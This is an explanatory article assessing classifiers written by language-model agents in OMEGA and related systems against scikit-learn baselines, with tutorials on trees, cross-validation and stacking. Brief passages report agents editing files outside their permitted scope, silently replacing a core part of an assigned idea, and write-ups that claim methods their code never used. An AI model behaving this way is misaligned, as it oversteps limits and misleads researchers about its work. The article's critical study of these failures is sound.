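# Machine-learning algorithms designed by language-model agents: how they compare with human-designed baselines

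## What it means for a language model to design a learning algorithm

A learning algorithm is a procedure that turns training data into a model that makes predictions. For decades people designed and coded these procedures themselves and tested them on standard datasets, but in the last few years researchers have begun to hand parts of this work to large language models. The language model suggests a method and writes it as a program, a second program runs it on data and scores it, and the system keeps whatever scores best. Researchers have used such systems to produce classifiers (programs that sort items into categories), optimisers, loss functions and whole training recipes.

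*OMEGA* (Nixon and Singh, 2026) applied the idea to classifiers. Its system wrote new classifiers and ran them on 20 datasets alongside the standard methods in scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library for Python. Several of the new classifiers scored higher than the library's random forest, a popular and fairly strong method. Such a result shows at least that one program scored higher than another on particular data. Whether it also shows that a language model invented something, or that the new program would be useful on other data, depends on how the program works, how the comparison was done and how many other programs the system tried first.

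### Learning from a table of flowers

Supervised classification starts from a table that contains the right answers. A standard teaching example is the Iris dataset, which the British statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher made famous in 1936. It holds measurements of 150 irises, fifty from each of three species. Here are six of the flowers, including two awkward cases.

| Flower | Petal length (cm) | Petal width (cm) | Species |
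|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 0.2 | setosa |
| B | 1.7 | 0.4 | setosa |
| C | 4.7 | 1.4 | versicolor |
| D | 4.8 | 1.8 | versicolor |
| E | 6.0 | 2.5 | virginica |
| F | 4.5 | 1.7 | virginica |

The measurements are the features, and the species is the label. The task is to name the species of a new flower from its petal measurements alone.

A decision tree does this with a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one feature. To pick a question, the algorithm tries every feature and cut-off and checks how mixed the two resulting groups are. A common measure of this is Gini impurity, $\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$, where $p_k$ is the share of the group that belongs to class $k$. In the table each species makes up a third, so the impurity is 3 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 0.67. A cut at a petal width of 0.8 cm puts A and B in a pure group (impurity 0) and leaves the other four evenly mixed (0.5). The average weighted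 by group size is 0.33, and no other single cut gives a lower one. The algorithm then repeats the search within each group.

The worked example in scikit-learn's *Decision Trees* guide fits a tree to all 150 flowers and stops after two rounds of questions. The tree labels a flower setosa if its petals are up to 0.80 cm wide, versicolor if they are wider than that but no more than 1.75 cm, and virginica if they are wider still. It gets four of the six flowers right but mistakes D for a virginica and F for a versicolor.

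A tree trained on only these six flowers could correct both mistakes with two more cuts, at 1.55 and 2.15 cm. The rule for the wider petals would then run versicolor, virginica, versicolor, virginica as the width increases. This rule fits the table perfectly but makes no botanical sense. Because of flower D alone, it classifies every iris with petals about 2 cm wide as versicolor, although more than half of the virginica flowers in the full dataset fall in that band. This is overfitting, in which a model memorises accidents of its training data.

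So researchers judge a model on test data, rows that the algorithm did not learn from. When data are scarce, they use cross-validation. With six flowers, one could form three pairs, train on two pairs and test on the third, repeat until each pair has been the test set, and average the scores. In scikit-learn's *Cross-validation* guide, a simple linear classifier scores 0.96, 1.00, 0.96, 0.96 and 1.00 in five such rounds on the Iris data. Each round tests on thirty flowers, so the classifier got one flower wrong in each round that scored 0.96 and none wrong in the other two.

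The guide also describes a subtler error, which is to try many settings and keep the one with the best test score. This leaks information about the test data into the model, so the score no longer measures performance on new cases. The remedy is to set aside another portion of the data and not use it until the final evaluation. A system that tries a thousand programs and reports the best test score makes the same error on a larger scale.

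Researchers often use three more methods as baselines, the existing methods they compare a new one against. The first is the random forest, which grows many trees and averages their predictions. Each tree gets its own random sample of the rows, drawn with replacement, so one tree's sample might include flower F twice and omit flower D. The algorithm may also limit the choice of feature at each question to a random subset. Individual trees still overfit, but in different ways, so averaging cancels some of their errors.

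Gradient boosting builds trees in sequence. The first tree is small and crude, and each later tree is trained to correct the errors that remain, so the later trees mainly improve predictions for flowers like D and F. scikit-learn's *Ensembles* guide rates gradient boosting as excellent for tabular data and recommends trying both boosting and forests.

Logistic regression is simpler than either. For two species, it computes a weighted sum of the measurements, $z = w_1 \cdot \text{length} + w_2 \cdot \text{width} + b$, and turns it into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training means finding good weights. The boundary between the species is always a straight line, which limits accuracy on some data but helps prevent overfitting on others.

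### One interface for every method

These methods have little in common inside, yet a scikit-learn user runs all of them with the same few lines:

```
model = RandomForestClassifier()
model.fit(train_petals, train_species)
model.score(test_petals, test_species)
```

The `fit` step learns from the training rows. A `predict` step, which `score` uses internally, returns a species for each new flower. To switch to logistic regression, the user changes only the name in the first line. *API design for machine learning software* (Buitinck, Louppe and colleagues, 2013) explains the reasoning behind this design, including the decision to let any object that follows the library's conventions stand in for a built-in method, whoever wrote it.

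A shared interface makes automatic search practical because the scorer, the fixed program that runs each candidate and returns a number, needs no information about how the candidate works. Nixon and Singh require every generated classifier to provide `fit` and `predict`, so one scorer can test a forest, a neural network or a new kind of model, and can do so thousands of times without a person reading any code. However, the search cannot find methods that need anything beyond a finished table, such as one that asks for extra measurements of flowers it cannot classify confidently, because they do not fit this interface.

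The empty brackets in the first line mean that the forest uses scikit-learn's default settings and that nobody has adjusted it to the data at hand. Every setting in scikit-learn has a default value, which Buitinck and colleagues intended as a sensible baseline for non-experts. "Better than scikit-learn's random forest" can therefore mean either better than a forest with default settings or better than a carefully tuned one.

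### Four levels of automation

People use "automated algorithm design" for work of very different depth. The shallowest kind is tuning, in which a program looks for good settings but leaves the algorithm unchanged. In an example from scikit-learn's *Getting Started* guide, a search tries five random combinations of settings for a random forest, with one to four trees and a maximum depth of five to nine, and keeps the one that does best in cross-validation. That combination has four trees and a maximum depth of nine. Both values are the highest allowed, so a better forest very likely lay outside the search range.

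A more ambitious system assembles a pipeline, a chain of steps such as filling in missing values, deriving new columns, training a model and combining several models. *SELA* (Chi, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to suggest options for each step and a tree search to decide which combination to try next. An agent (a language model that works in a loop with tools) then wrote and ran the code. SELA beat each competing system on 65% to 80% of 20 datasets. It chose from standard methods, such as median imputation, polynomial features and stacking.

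Assembly can beat a random forest with very little effort. On two of the four Iris measurements, scikit-learn's documentation reports a cross-validated accuracy of 0.94 for a random forest and 0.95 for a majority vote among a forest, a logistic regression and a third simple classifier. Here is a program that outscores the library's forest, and nobody would call it a discovery. (Logistic regression alone also scored 0.95.)

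A system can change just one component of a learning algorithm. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DiscoGen, a generator of such tasks. A task might let the agent change only the loss function, the formula that turns a neural network's mistakes into the number that training is meant to reduce. The optimiser, the network and the training loop keep their standard form. If the agent edits those files anyway, DiscoGen overwrites the changes before the final test, which uses datasets held out from the search. Any improvement in that test must therefore come from the new loss.

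The deepest level is a whole algorithm written from scratch. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) started from empty programs with three slots, for setting up, predicting and learning, and used a search to fill them. The search combined 65 operations of roughly high-school level, such as multiplying a vector by a number. By design, these operations excluded derivatives and all machine-learning concepts.

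Many results presented as discoveries turn out, when one reads the code, to be tuning or combinations of existing methods. OMEGA's top-ranked entry, MetaSynthesisClassifier, trains scikit-learn's logistic regression, random forest and decision tree, then trains a second logistic regression on their predictions. This is stacking, which David Wolpert published in 1992 and scikit-learn includes as StackingClassifier. Another OMEGA classifier, DirectionalForest, goes further by multiplying each column by 1, 0 or −1 before growing a fairly ordinary forest. Goldie and colleagues point to the same tendency in an earlier benchmark, where agents given a complete working implementation to improve fell back on tuning its settings.

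A higher score is still useful to a hospital that wants better predictions, whether it comes from a new idea or a well-chosen combination of old ones. The difference matters a great deal, though, for judging whether machines can do machine-learning research.

### From AutoML to language models

Efforts to automate this work predate language models, and the field is known as AutoML. Systems such as Auto-WEKA (2013) and Auto-sklearn (2015) choose among a fixed list of models, adjust their settings and combine the best ones. From about 2016, architecture search extended this approach to neural networks, with a program deciding how to arrange the layers. Real and colleagues pointed out that experts had designed the layers, and had chosen them so well that almost any arrangement worked. In comparisons on such search spaces, sophisticated search methods often did only slightly better than choosing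 arrangements at random.

AutoML-Zero was an attempt to take the human expert out of algorithm design. Its evolutionary search repeatedly picked a few programs at random, copied the best of them, changed the copy slightly and deleted the oldest program. The team scored candidates on small, simplified tasks and reused the old score whenever a new program behaved just like an earlier one, which helped a single processor core get through 2,000 to 10,000 candidates a second. The search needed that speed because, even for fitting a straight-line relationship, only about one random program in ten million beat a simple hand-written method. On pairs of image classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, the best evolved algorithm reached 84.06% accuracy, against 82.22% for a small neural network and 77.65% for logistic regression. The comparison was fair because the team tuned both baselines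 with as much computing power as it had spent on finding and tuning the evolved algorithm. The lead also held on three other image collections. But the baselines were elementary, and the search space could not express convolution, a technique that the strong image classifiers of the time relied on. Researchers already knew the useful techniques in the winning algorithm, which included normalised gradients and a form of weight averaging.

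FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems from Google DeepMind, use a language model to write programs in place of AutoML-Zero's random edits. (Nixon and Singh's literature review applies the name AlphaEvolve to the 2020 AutoML-Zero paper, but they are separate systems.) A model trained on a large share of the world's public code often needs only one attempt, rather than ten million, to produce a working classifier. This training also makes it harder to judge whether the programs are novel. AutoML-Zero's rediscovery of weight averaging was evidence of real search because it had no access to the papers that describe the technique, whereas a language model that writes weight averaging was most likely trained on them.

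### The loop

Most of the language-model systems run some version of the same cycle:

1. Propose. The language model, or a person, describes an idea in words. One of OMEGA's prompts asks for a forest in which the randomness of each tree depends on how noisy its sample of the data is.
2. Write. The language model turns the description into code with the required interface, here `fit` and `predict`.
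3. Run. The system trains the candidate on the training rows. If the program crashes, many systems send the error message back to the language model for a repair.
4. Score. The scorer compares the candidate's predictions with the true labels and returns a number, often an average over several datasets.
5. Select. The system keeps the best candidates and either stops or uses them as material for the next round of proposals.

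In this cycle, people still choose the datasets, write the scorer, pick the baseline, and decide how much tuning the baseline gets. A performance gap between a generated classifier and a random forest can come from any of these choices as well as from the idea in the first step.

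## How a system proposes, writes and repairs a new classifier

OMEGA begins with a list of base models, such as the random forest, and a list of what Nixon and Singh call research principles. For each base model, a language model receives the principles and returns ten ways to modify the base model. The system splits the reply into separate ideas and uses each one as the prompt for a new program.

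The paper does not include the lists, but its prompts are a fair guide to their contents. Examples include abstraction layers in a random forest, a bias-variance step during training, and feature selection guided by entropy. Nixon's earlier package of generated algorithms applies the same themes to k-nearest neighbours, a method that labels a new item according to the most similar training rows. Its classes include MultiLevelAbstractionKNN, EntropyGuidedKNN and BiasVarianceOptimizedKNNEnsemble. The ideas therefore seem to come from pairing models with principles. This produces many ideas with little effort, and each starts from a method that already works, but the results rarely move far from the listed methods. Nine of the ten best-scoring prompts in the paper are for changes to decision trees or forests.

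People could also type in their own ideas, which entered the system at the same point and went through the same steps. Nixon and Singh label each classifier "User" or "System" according to where its prompt came from. Both kinds are generated classifiers, because a language model wrote the code, but only the system-prompted ones help show whether a machine can come up with the idea. The three highest-ranked entries came from human prompts and the next four from system prompts. The paper gives the code for the top entry, MetaSynthesisClassifier, but not the prompt, so it is unclear whether the person asked for stacking or just for a better way to combine models.

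### One idea from prompt to working code

The language model must write its classifier as a class that inherits from BaseEstimator, the base class for all scikit-learn models. BaseEstimator provides the functions that scikit-learn's tools use to read and change a model's settings, so the language model does not have to write them.

Stating such requirements can matter a great deal. Necula (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 to write programs that fetch figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* The first version of the instructions left out two formatting rules that the scorer applied. With error feedback and up to three attempts, the share of correct answers was 23 percentage points lower under that version than under instructions that stated the rules.

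OMEGA's published prompts include a request for a forest in which the number of features each tree gets depends on the estimated intrinsic dimensionality of its sample of rows, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the data vary. For example, long iris petals also tend to be wide, so petal length and width together have little more than one dimension. The rationale is presumably that a tree needs fewer features when they largely repeat one another, and that trees with fewer features differ more, which makes averaging them more useful.

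Nixon and Singh do not print the resulting program, so the code, error and repair below are illustrations. The core of the `fit` step might look like this:

```
for _ in range(self.n_trees):
    rows = rng.integers(0, len(X), len(X))
    k = PCA(n_components=0.95).fit(X[rows]).n_components_
    cols = rng.choice(X.shape[1], k, replace=False)
    tree = DecisionTreeClassifier().fit(X[rows][:, cols], y[rows])
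    self.trees_.append(tree)
```

For each tree, the program draws a random sample of rows. It then uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation, to count how many directions it takes to cover 95% of the variance. That count, `k`, is the estimate of dimensionality. The program picks `k` columns at random and trains the tree on them.

Training works. But suppose that the `predict` step hands every tree the whole table, with all four Iris measurements, although each tree has learned from only two. scikit-learn then stops with an error:

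```
ValueError: X has 4 features, but DecisionTreeClassifier
is expecting 2 features as input.
```

OMEGA captures the stack trace, which is the error message together with the chain of function calls that led to it, and sends it back to the language model. A good repair stores each tree's columns along with the tree and uses them again for prediction:

```
self.trees_.append((tree, cols))                  # in fit
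votes = [tree.predict(X[:, cols])
         for tree, cols in self.trees_]           # in predict
```

Once the program runs, it goes to the scorer. OMEGA allows a fixed number of retries, but Nixon and Singh do not say how many. If the program still crashes after the last retry, the system discards it and asks the user to try again. An idea that is hard to code can therefore be discarded before it is tested on data.

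Not every system has a repair step. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes search systems in which the language model sends a single reply per round, so a crash wastes the round. The paper's own system, Vesper, uses a coding agent that can run and fix the program within a session. This uses several times as many tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure text) but produces better candidates.

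Self-repair gets more programs working. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) tested a simple version of the loop on seven language models from 2024 and 2025. Each repair prompt contained the problem, the previous code and the error message. On 164 short programming problems, up to four rounds of repair raised the share solved by 5 to 17 percentage points, and most of the gain came in the first two rounds.

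A repair is also another attempt, so it is hard to say how much the error message adds. Arimbur found that the smallest of four models solved slightly more problems with five independent attempts than with repair. The three larger models did at least as well with repair and used far fewer tokens. Necula kept the number of attempts equal and found no benefit from the messages. Claude Sonnet 5 got 69 of 90 answers right both with them and when the system just sent the original request again. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026), which studied programs that control robots, found that the benefit depended on the size of the model. Error feedback beat fresh attempts by 18 percentage points for small models, but a larger model recovered from the same 52 of 55 failures either way. Even for the small models, feedback from a different run of the same task helped about as much.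 For OMEGA, the retries may well matter more than the stack traces.

OMEGA also has a loop for improving programs that already run. It either gives the language model the old prompt, asks for a new one and generates code from that, or gives it the old code and asks for new code. With the forest above, a new prompt might ask for a separate estimate of dimensionality for each species, while a code rewrite might keep the class and turn the 95% threshold into an adjustable setting. Nixon and Singh list the old prompt or the old code as context for these rewrites, but not the classifier's score. If the language model gets nothing else, it has no information about which of its earlier attempts did well.

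### Other starting points

Ideas can also come from the research literature. *CodeScientist* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs experiments on language-model agents in simulated environments. For each batch of ideas, the system put two papers chosen at random from a collection of 57 into the prompt and asked the language model to combine them, extend them or challenge their assumptions. The prompt also summarised ten code blocks, which were short working examples of common tasks such as calling a language model or drawing a plot. The team added the summaries because nearly all the ideas in early trials had been too complex or too vague for the system to carry out.

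The papers give the language model recent research questions, and the code blocks give it working code for the awkward parts, but its ideas lean towards experiments that the blocks can support. Even with the papers, most ideas were near-duplicates or mechanical variations, such as applying a known method to another benchmark.

In the study by Jansen and colleagues, people chose the papers, prepared the code blocks, picked 50 of about 2,000 ideas, wrote a few sentences of advice on each and checked the results. The system tried each idea five times, with up to 25 rounds of debugging per attempt. Only 41% of the 250 attempts finished. The system flagged 19 results as interesting, and six of them passed outside review, a reading of the code and an attempt at replication. In a pilot without human help, 100 ideas produced about two results that passed an internal review.

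A much simpler method is to give an agent one file containing a working class and let it edit the file. *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) does this for regression, which predicts a number instead of a category. The agent keeps a table of every model it has tried, with the idea and the scores, so later edits can build on what worked. The prompt forbids putting a library model into the file and adjusting its settings, but most of the ten models that the team examined closely still had a standard predictor inside. Much of the novelty was in how the models displayed what they had learned, which was also part of the goal.

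An agent that starts from an empty module has no example to copy. It receives only a function's inputs and outputs and has to write the rest. When Goldie and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.2, it produced a valid solution in 75% of attempts from empty modules and 92% from working baselines, but the algorithms that began as baselines often stayed close to the original. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* reports a similar pattern, with smaller changes when a model edited an old program than when it wrote a new one. An empty module leaves more room for new designs, although the agent still has to fit them to inputs and outputs that somebody else chose.

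In *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026), a researcher splits an existing model into five modules and an agent writes several alternatives for each. An ordinary search program then looks for the best combination on each dataset. The agent writes these alternatives only once per base model, which saves a lot of computing. Every combination keeps the structure of a good model, but the search can't test ideas that need a different structure.

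### Programs that run but do something else

Self-repair shows that a program runs on the data the system tried, but the program may still crash on other data. Goldie and colleagues found that agents' programs often failed because they hard-coded the dimensions of the discovery datasets. DirectionalForest, one of the two classifiers whose code Nixon and Singh print, counts the trees' votes with a function that accepts only whole numbers, so it would stop with an error on labels such as "setosa".

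The loop also doesn't compare a program with its description. The repaired forest above is meant to vary the number of features from tree to tree, but on the Iris data it almost never would, and no error message would appear. One direction accounts for about 92% of the variance in the four measurements and two account for about 98%, so nearly every sample gives `k` = 2. In a table with income in dollars and age in years, income would make up almost all the variance. Every tree would then get a single column, again without an error message, unless the program rescaled the columns first.

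DirectionalForest has the same trouble in earnest. It is supposed to orient each feature so that the trees can find better splits, and it calculates the direction as

$$d = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_c (\mu_c - \mu)\Big),$$

where $\mu_c$ is the feature's mean in class $c$ and $\mu$ is its mean over all rows. Where $d$ is −1, the program flips the feature's sign. But a tree can split "wider than 0.8 cm" just as well as "less than −0.8", so flipping leaves the possible splits unchanged. Where $d$ is 0, the program wipes out the column. With classes of equal size, as in the full Iris table, the overall mean is the average of the class means and the sum is zero for every feature. Which columns survive then depends on tiny rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.

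Another flaw in the code is that it trains every tree on all the rows and passes each one the same random seed. If a user sets that seed to a fixed number, as researchers often do to make results repeatable, all hundred trees are identical. With the default settings the trees differ, and on most data the forest works reasonably well despite an unnecessary extra step, so a reader can't detect the flaw from its high score.

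Repairs can move a program away from the idea it was meant to implement. The easiest fix for the error in the worked example would be to train every tree on all the columns, but that would produce an ordinary forest. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, call this implementation drift and saw it in several of their attempts to automate research. In one, a coding agent hit time limits with only 1% of the training done and replaced the tree-search planner, a central part of the idea, with a simpler standard method.

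Errors of this kind are hard to fix even when a test exposes them. Arimbur's models repaired about 77% of errors caused by undefined names, but only about 45% of those where the program ran and gave a wrong answer. All 90 of Necula's programs ran after repair, but 21 returned wrong results when checked against the correct figures. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, applies a similar standard to systems that turn papers into code, under which the code should reproduce the paper's numbers as well as compile. A new classifier has no earlier numbers to reproduce, and if its accuracy is poor, either the idea or the code may be at fault.

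Asking the language model to check its own work does not reliably solve this. In CodeScientist's debugging step, the model checks whether an experiment ran faithfully as well as successfully. According to the write-up of one experiment that passed, an agent did better when it built and verified a graph of its surroundings. Two of three outside reviewers, who read only the write-up, judged the result sound. A member of Jansen's team read the code and found that the agents never used the graph and picked actions at random.

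Machine-written papers often describe a method that differs from their code. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, used a language model to compare the two in 75 such papers. The share of papers in which they matched ranged from 20% to 80% across four existing systems, and was 14 of 15 for the team's own system. The test was lenient, since only a fundamentally different algorithm counted as a mismatch.

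Separately checking whether each candidate program follows its assigned idea seems worthwhile. In the system described in *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms* (2026), a language model reads each finished program and answers "yes", "partial" or "no", regardless of the program's score. Without this check, the search might abandon a good idea because of a program that never implemented it. Strong models such as GPT-5.5 strayed from their instructions less often than smaller open-weight ones. Nixon and Singh describe no comparable check in OMEGA.

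Even faithful programs for the same idea can score differently. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) fixed the written description of each idea and had agents implement it independently several times, on 31 tabular classification tasks. Programs selected for their scores beat fresh implementations of the same ideas by about 0.4 percentage points of accuracy. The estimate is shaky, and in one analysis removing a single task nearly eliminated the advantage. But it suggests that part of a generated classifier's score may come from the particular program and would be lost if someone coded the idea again.

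## The generated classifiers scored against scikit-learn

Once a generated classifier runs, OMEGA's scorer tests it on infinity-bench, a collection of 20 classification datasets from scikit-learn and OpenML, a public repository of machine-learning data. The datasets come from biology, medicine, education and other fields, and vary in size and number of classes. The scorer records only accuracy, the share of rows that a classifier labels correctly. It doesn't measure training time or the quality of a classifier's probabilities.

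Nixon and Singh noticed that many classifiers came close to 100% on the easier datasets, so they rescaled each accuracy before averaging:

$$n_{m,d} = \frac{s_{m,d} - \min_d}{\max_d - \min_d}$$

Here $s_{m,d}$ is the accuracy of method $m$ on dataset $d$, and $\min_d$ and $\max_d$ are the lowest and highest accuracies that any method reached on that dataset. On each dataset, the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1. A method's min-max score is the average of these values over the 20 datasets.

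| Rank | Classifier | Min-max score | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MetaSynthesisClassifier | 0.9474 | human prompt |
| 2 | VotingEnsembleClassifier | 0.9445 | human prompt |
| 3 | RandomForestClassifier | 0.9401 | human prompt |
| 4 | DirectionalForest | 0.9350 | system prompt |
| 5 | DimAwareForest | 0.9347 | system prompt |
| 6 | CompressionGuidedForest | 0.9336 | system prompt |
| 7 | AdaptiveAggressivenessClassifier | 0.9307 | system prompt |
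| 8 | HierarchicalRandomForestClassifier | 0.9305 | human prompt |
| 11 | Random forest | 0.9285 | scikit-learn |
| 19 | MLPClassifier (a small neural network) | 0.9174 | scikit-learn |
| 21 | HistGradientBoosting (a fast form of gradient boosting) | 0.9141 | scikit-learn |
| 59 | Logistic regression | 0.8708 | scikit-learn |

Ten entries rank above scikit-learn's random forest. The best leads it by 0.0189 but began with a person's idea. DirectionalForest's lead of 0.0065 is therefore the relevant one for judging whether a machine can come up with a better classifier on its own.

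The third-place entry came from a human prompt but has the same name as scikit-learn's own forest, which it beats by 0.0116. Nixon and Singh do not print its code. If it is more or less an ordinary forest, as its name suggests, then two ordinary forests can differ on this test by nearly twice DirectionalForest's lead.

### What a lead of 0.0065 amounts to

A min-max score places a method's accuracy on a scale from 0 for the worst method to 1 for the best. If the worst method on a dataset gets 60% and the best gets 95%, a lead of 0.0065 is worth 0.0065 × 35, or about 0.23 percentage points. On a test set of 1,000 rows, that is about two more correct predictions. The actual conversion depends on each dataset's range, which the paper does not list. But DirectionalForest's lead over scikit-learn's forest is only about a ninth of that forest's lead over logistic regression.

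The lead may also come from very few datasets. An average of 0.0065 over 20 datasets is a total of 0.13, which could come from one small dataset. For example, if the collection includes Iris with a test set of 30 flowers, and the methods get from 27 to 30 of them right, the range is three flowers. One more correct flower would then raise a classifier's score on Iris by 0.33 and its average over the 20 datasets by 0.017, more than twice DirectionalForest's lead.

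Min-max scores also depend on which other methods are in the pool. Here are some invented accuracies on two datasets:

| Method | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| New classifier | 90% | 93% |
| Random forest | 88% | 94% |
| Logistic regression | 80% | 90% |

The range on dataset 1 is 10 points, so the new classifier scores 1.00 and the forest 0.80. On dataset 2 the range is 4 points, and they score 0.75 and 1.00. The forest therefore has the higher average, 0.90 to 0.875. If a fourth, badly broken program is added that gets 80% on dataset 1 and 50% on dataset 2, the range on dataset 2 grows to 44 points and the new classifier's score there rises to 0.98. The new classifier then wins by 0.99 to 0.90, although its predictions and the forest's are the same as before.

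OMEGA's pool very likely contains programs that failed badly on some datasets. Logistic regression ranks 59th but averages 0.87, so on a typical dataset it is much closer to the best method than to the worst. Where some program failed badly, the range is wide and the differences between good methods almost vanish. The datasets where no program failed badly therefore have the most influence on the order at the top.

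### The top entry and scikit-learn's own stacking

MetaSynthesisClassifier is a competent implementation of stacking. Its logistic regression, random forest and decision tree each produce a probability for every class, and a final logistic regression combines them. Iris has three classes, so the final model combines nine probabilities for each flower.

Training the final model is the tricky part. A decision tree that has memorised flower F, the awkward virginica, gives the correct species a probability of 1. If the final model learned from predictions like that, it would put nearly all its weight on the tree and little on the other two models. To avoid this, the program runs five rounds of cross-validation, so that every training row gets predictions from models that did not train on it. The final model, a logistic regression, learns from those predictions. The program then retrains the base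 models on all the rows to use them on new data.

scikit-learn's *StackingClassifier*, which has been in the library since version 0.22, follows the same procedure and even calls the same function, `cross_val_predict`, to collect the predictions. With it, the top entry in OMEGA's ranking shrinks to a few lines:

```
StackingClassifier(
    estimators=[
        ("lr", LogisticRegression(max_iter=1000, random_state=42)),
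        ("rf", RandomForestClassifier(random_state=42)),
        ("dt", DecisionTreeClassifier(random_state=42))],
    final_estimator=LogisticRegression(max_iter=1000, random_state=42))
```

OMEGA's program and scikit-learn's version also share an option to pass the original features to the final model, which scikit-learn calls `passthrough`, and both leave it off by default. They differ slightly when there are only two classes. Each base model then produces two probabilities that add up to 1, so one is redundant. scikit-learn drops it, but OMEGA's program keeps it, which slightly weakens the penalty that logistic regression places on large weights.

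Nixon and Singh acknowledge that the method is stacking and cite Wolpert's 1992 paper, but their table of baselines doesn't include a stacked model. They compare a random forest with a program that contains the same kind of random forest and two other models. The program also trains six forests, one in each of five rounds of cross-validation and one at the end, while the baseline trains one.

Such a program would be expected to come out ahead. On a dataset where a straight boundary works well, logistic regression may beat the forest, and the final model can then give it more weight. Over 20 varied datasets, this helps to avoid the forest's worst results. Judging by its name, the second-placed VotingEnsembleClassifier probably benefits in a similar way. Running OMEGA's program against the `StackingClassifier` above would test whether the program adds anything, and the two would very likely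 tie.

### DirectionalForest without its directions

DirectionalForest matters more for the question of machine invention because a language model came up with the idea. Nixon and Singh say that orienting the features lets the trees concentrate on complicated patterns without having to discover each feature's polarity. But a decision tree has no polarity to discover, since flipping a column's sign leaves it with the same possible splits. Each split also has the same Gini impurity, which depends only on which rows are in each group. A flip can therefore affect the tree only when two splits tie and the search order decides between them.

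The number that determines the flip is also an odd quantity. Suppose there are two classes, which make up shares $p$ and $1-p$ of the rows and have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ on some feature. The overall mean is $\mu = p\mu_1 + (1-p)\mu_2$, so

$$\mu_1 - \mu = (1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_2), \qquad \mu_2 - \mu = -p(\mu_1 - \mu_2).$$

DirectionalForest adds the two and takes the sign of the result:

$$d = \operatorname{sign}\big((1-2p)(\mu_1 - \mu_2)\big).$$

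The direction is therefore positive when the rarer class has the higher mean. For example, sick patients in a clinic's table might have an average temperature of 39 °C and healthy ones 37 °C. If 20% of the patients are sick, the sum is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the direction is 1. If 80% are sick, the sum is −1.2 and the direction is −1, although the illness and the average temperatures are the same. If exactly half are sick, the sum is 0, and the program multiplies the temperatures by 0, which erases the most useful column in the table. A random split into training and test rows rarely leaves the classes exactly equal, so most columns survive, but their signs depend partly on chance.

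Since the directions do nothing useful, any real advantage must come from other differences between this program and the library's forest. scikit-learn's *RandomForestClassifier* has the same default number of trees (100), the same lack of a depth limit, and the same rule for how many columns to consider at each question. The remaining differences are these:

| | Library's forest | DirectionalForest |
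|---|---|---|
| Rows for each tree | random sample, drawn with replacement | all training rows |
| Combining the trees | average of their class probabilities | one vote per tree |
| Random seed | a different one for each tree | the same setting for every tree |

With the default settings, it hardly matters whether a program averages its trees' probabilities or counts their votes. Both programs keep splitting the training rows until each final group contains a single class or rows that can't be told apart. A tree's probabilities are then nearly always 0 or 1, so the two methods give nearly the same result.

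The remaining difference is that each DirectionalForest tree trains on every row, while a random sample drawn with replacement misses about 37% of the rows in a large table. A scikit-learn user can get the same behaviour with `RandomForestClassifier(bootstrap=False)`. This could plausibly produce a small lead on some datasets because each tree has more data to learn from, although the trees also become more alike. Extremely randomised trees, a 2006 variant of the forest that scikit-learn also includes, already use all the rows by default.

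Running the library's forest with that one setting changed would show how much of the 0.0065 the setting accounts for, but Nixon and Singh do not report such a run. Without it, the paper's best evidence for a machine-invented classifier rests on an idea that cannot work as described and a sampling choice that the paper's account of the method doesn't discuss.

A whole-number seed has a larger effect, because it fixes the choice of columns at each question and so makes all hundred trees identical. The forest then makes the same predictions as a single tree, and usually does worse than an ordinary decision tree, which can choose from every column at each question. scikit-learn's forest avoids this problem by using the seed to generate a new seed for each tree.

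A single handicapped tree would be unlikely to reach fourth place, so the scorer probably ran DirectionalForest without a seed. A second run would then grow different trees and get a somewhat different score, unless the scorer fixed Python's random numbers another way.

### Four language models on ten prompts

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all the generated classifiers in the main ranking. In a second experiment, Nixon and Singh compared it with three other models from 2025. They report results for 40 classifiers, one from each model for each of the ten prompts that did best on average across the four models.

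| Language model | Average score | Best | Worst | Classifiers above 0.9285 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.9162 | 0.9322 | 0.8901 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.9039 | 0.9295 | 0.8756 | 1 |
| grok-code-fast-1 | 0.9017 | 0.9290 | 0.8578 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.8736 | 0.9202 | 0.8315 | 0 |

(Claude's ten scores in fact average 0.8756, so the paper's figure is probably a slip.)

The last column counts the classifiers that beat the library's random forest in the main ranking. The comparison is fair only if both experiments rescaled accuracy against the same pool of methods, which the paper does not confirm. If they did, 36 of the 40 classifiers lost to the random forest, even though they came from the ten best prompts.

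Nixon and Singh found that the four language models scored quite similarly, and suggest that the quality of the prompt may matter more than the choice of model. Their scores give little support to that idea. The best prompt averages 0.923 across the four models and the worst 0.879, a difference of 0.044. The best and worst models differ by nearly as much, about 0.041. For a single prompt, the best and worst of the four models' classifiers differ by 0.048 on average.

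The largest gaps come from the prompts that ask for randomness to vary from tree to tree. For example, when asked for a forest that adapts to the intrinsic dimensionality of the data, Gemini wrote one that scored 0.9322 and Claude wrote one that scored 0.8456. Claude also wrote DimAwareForest, which scored 0.9347 in the main ranking. If it came from the same prompt, as its name suggests, then Claude's two attempts at the same idea scored 0.089 apart. That would be almost fourteen times DirectionalForest's lead over scikit-learn's forest, and it would fit with what Ning and colleagues found about separate implementations of one idea.

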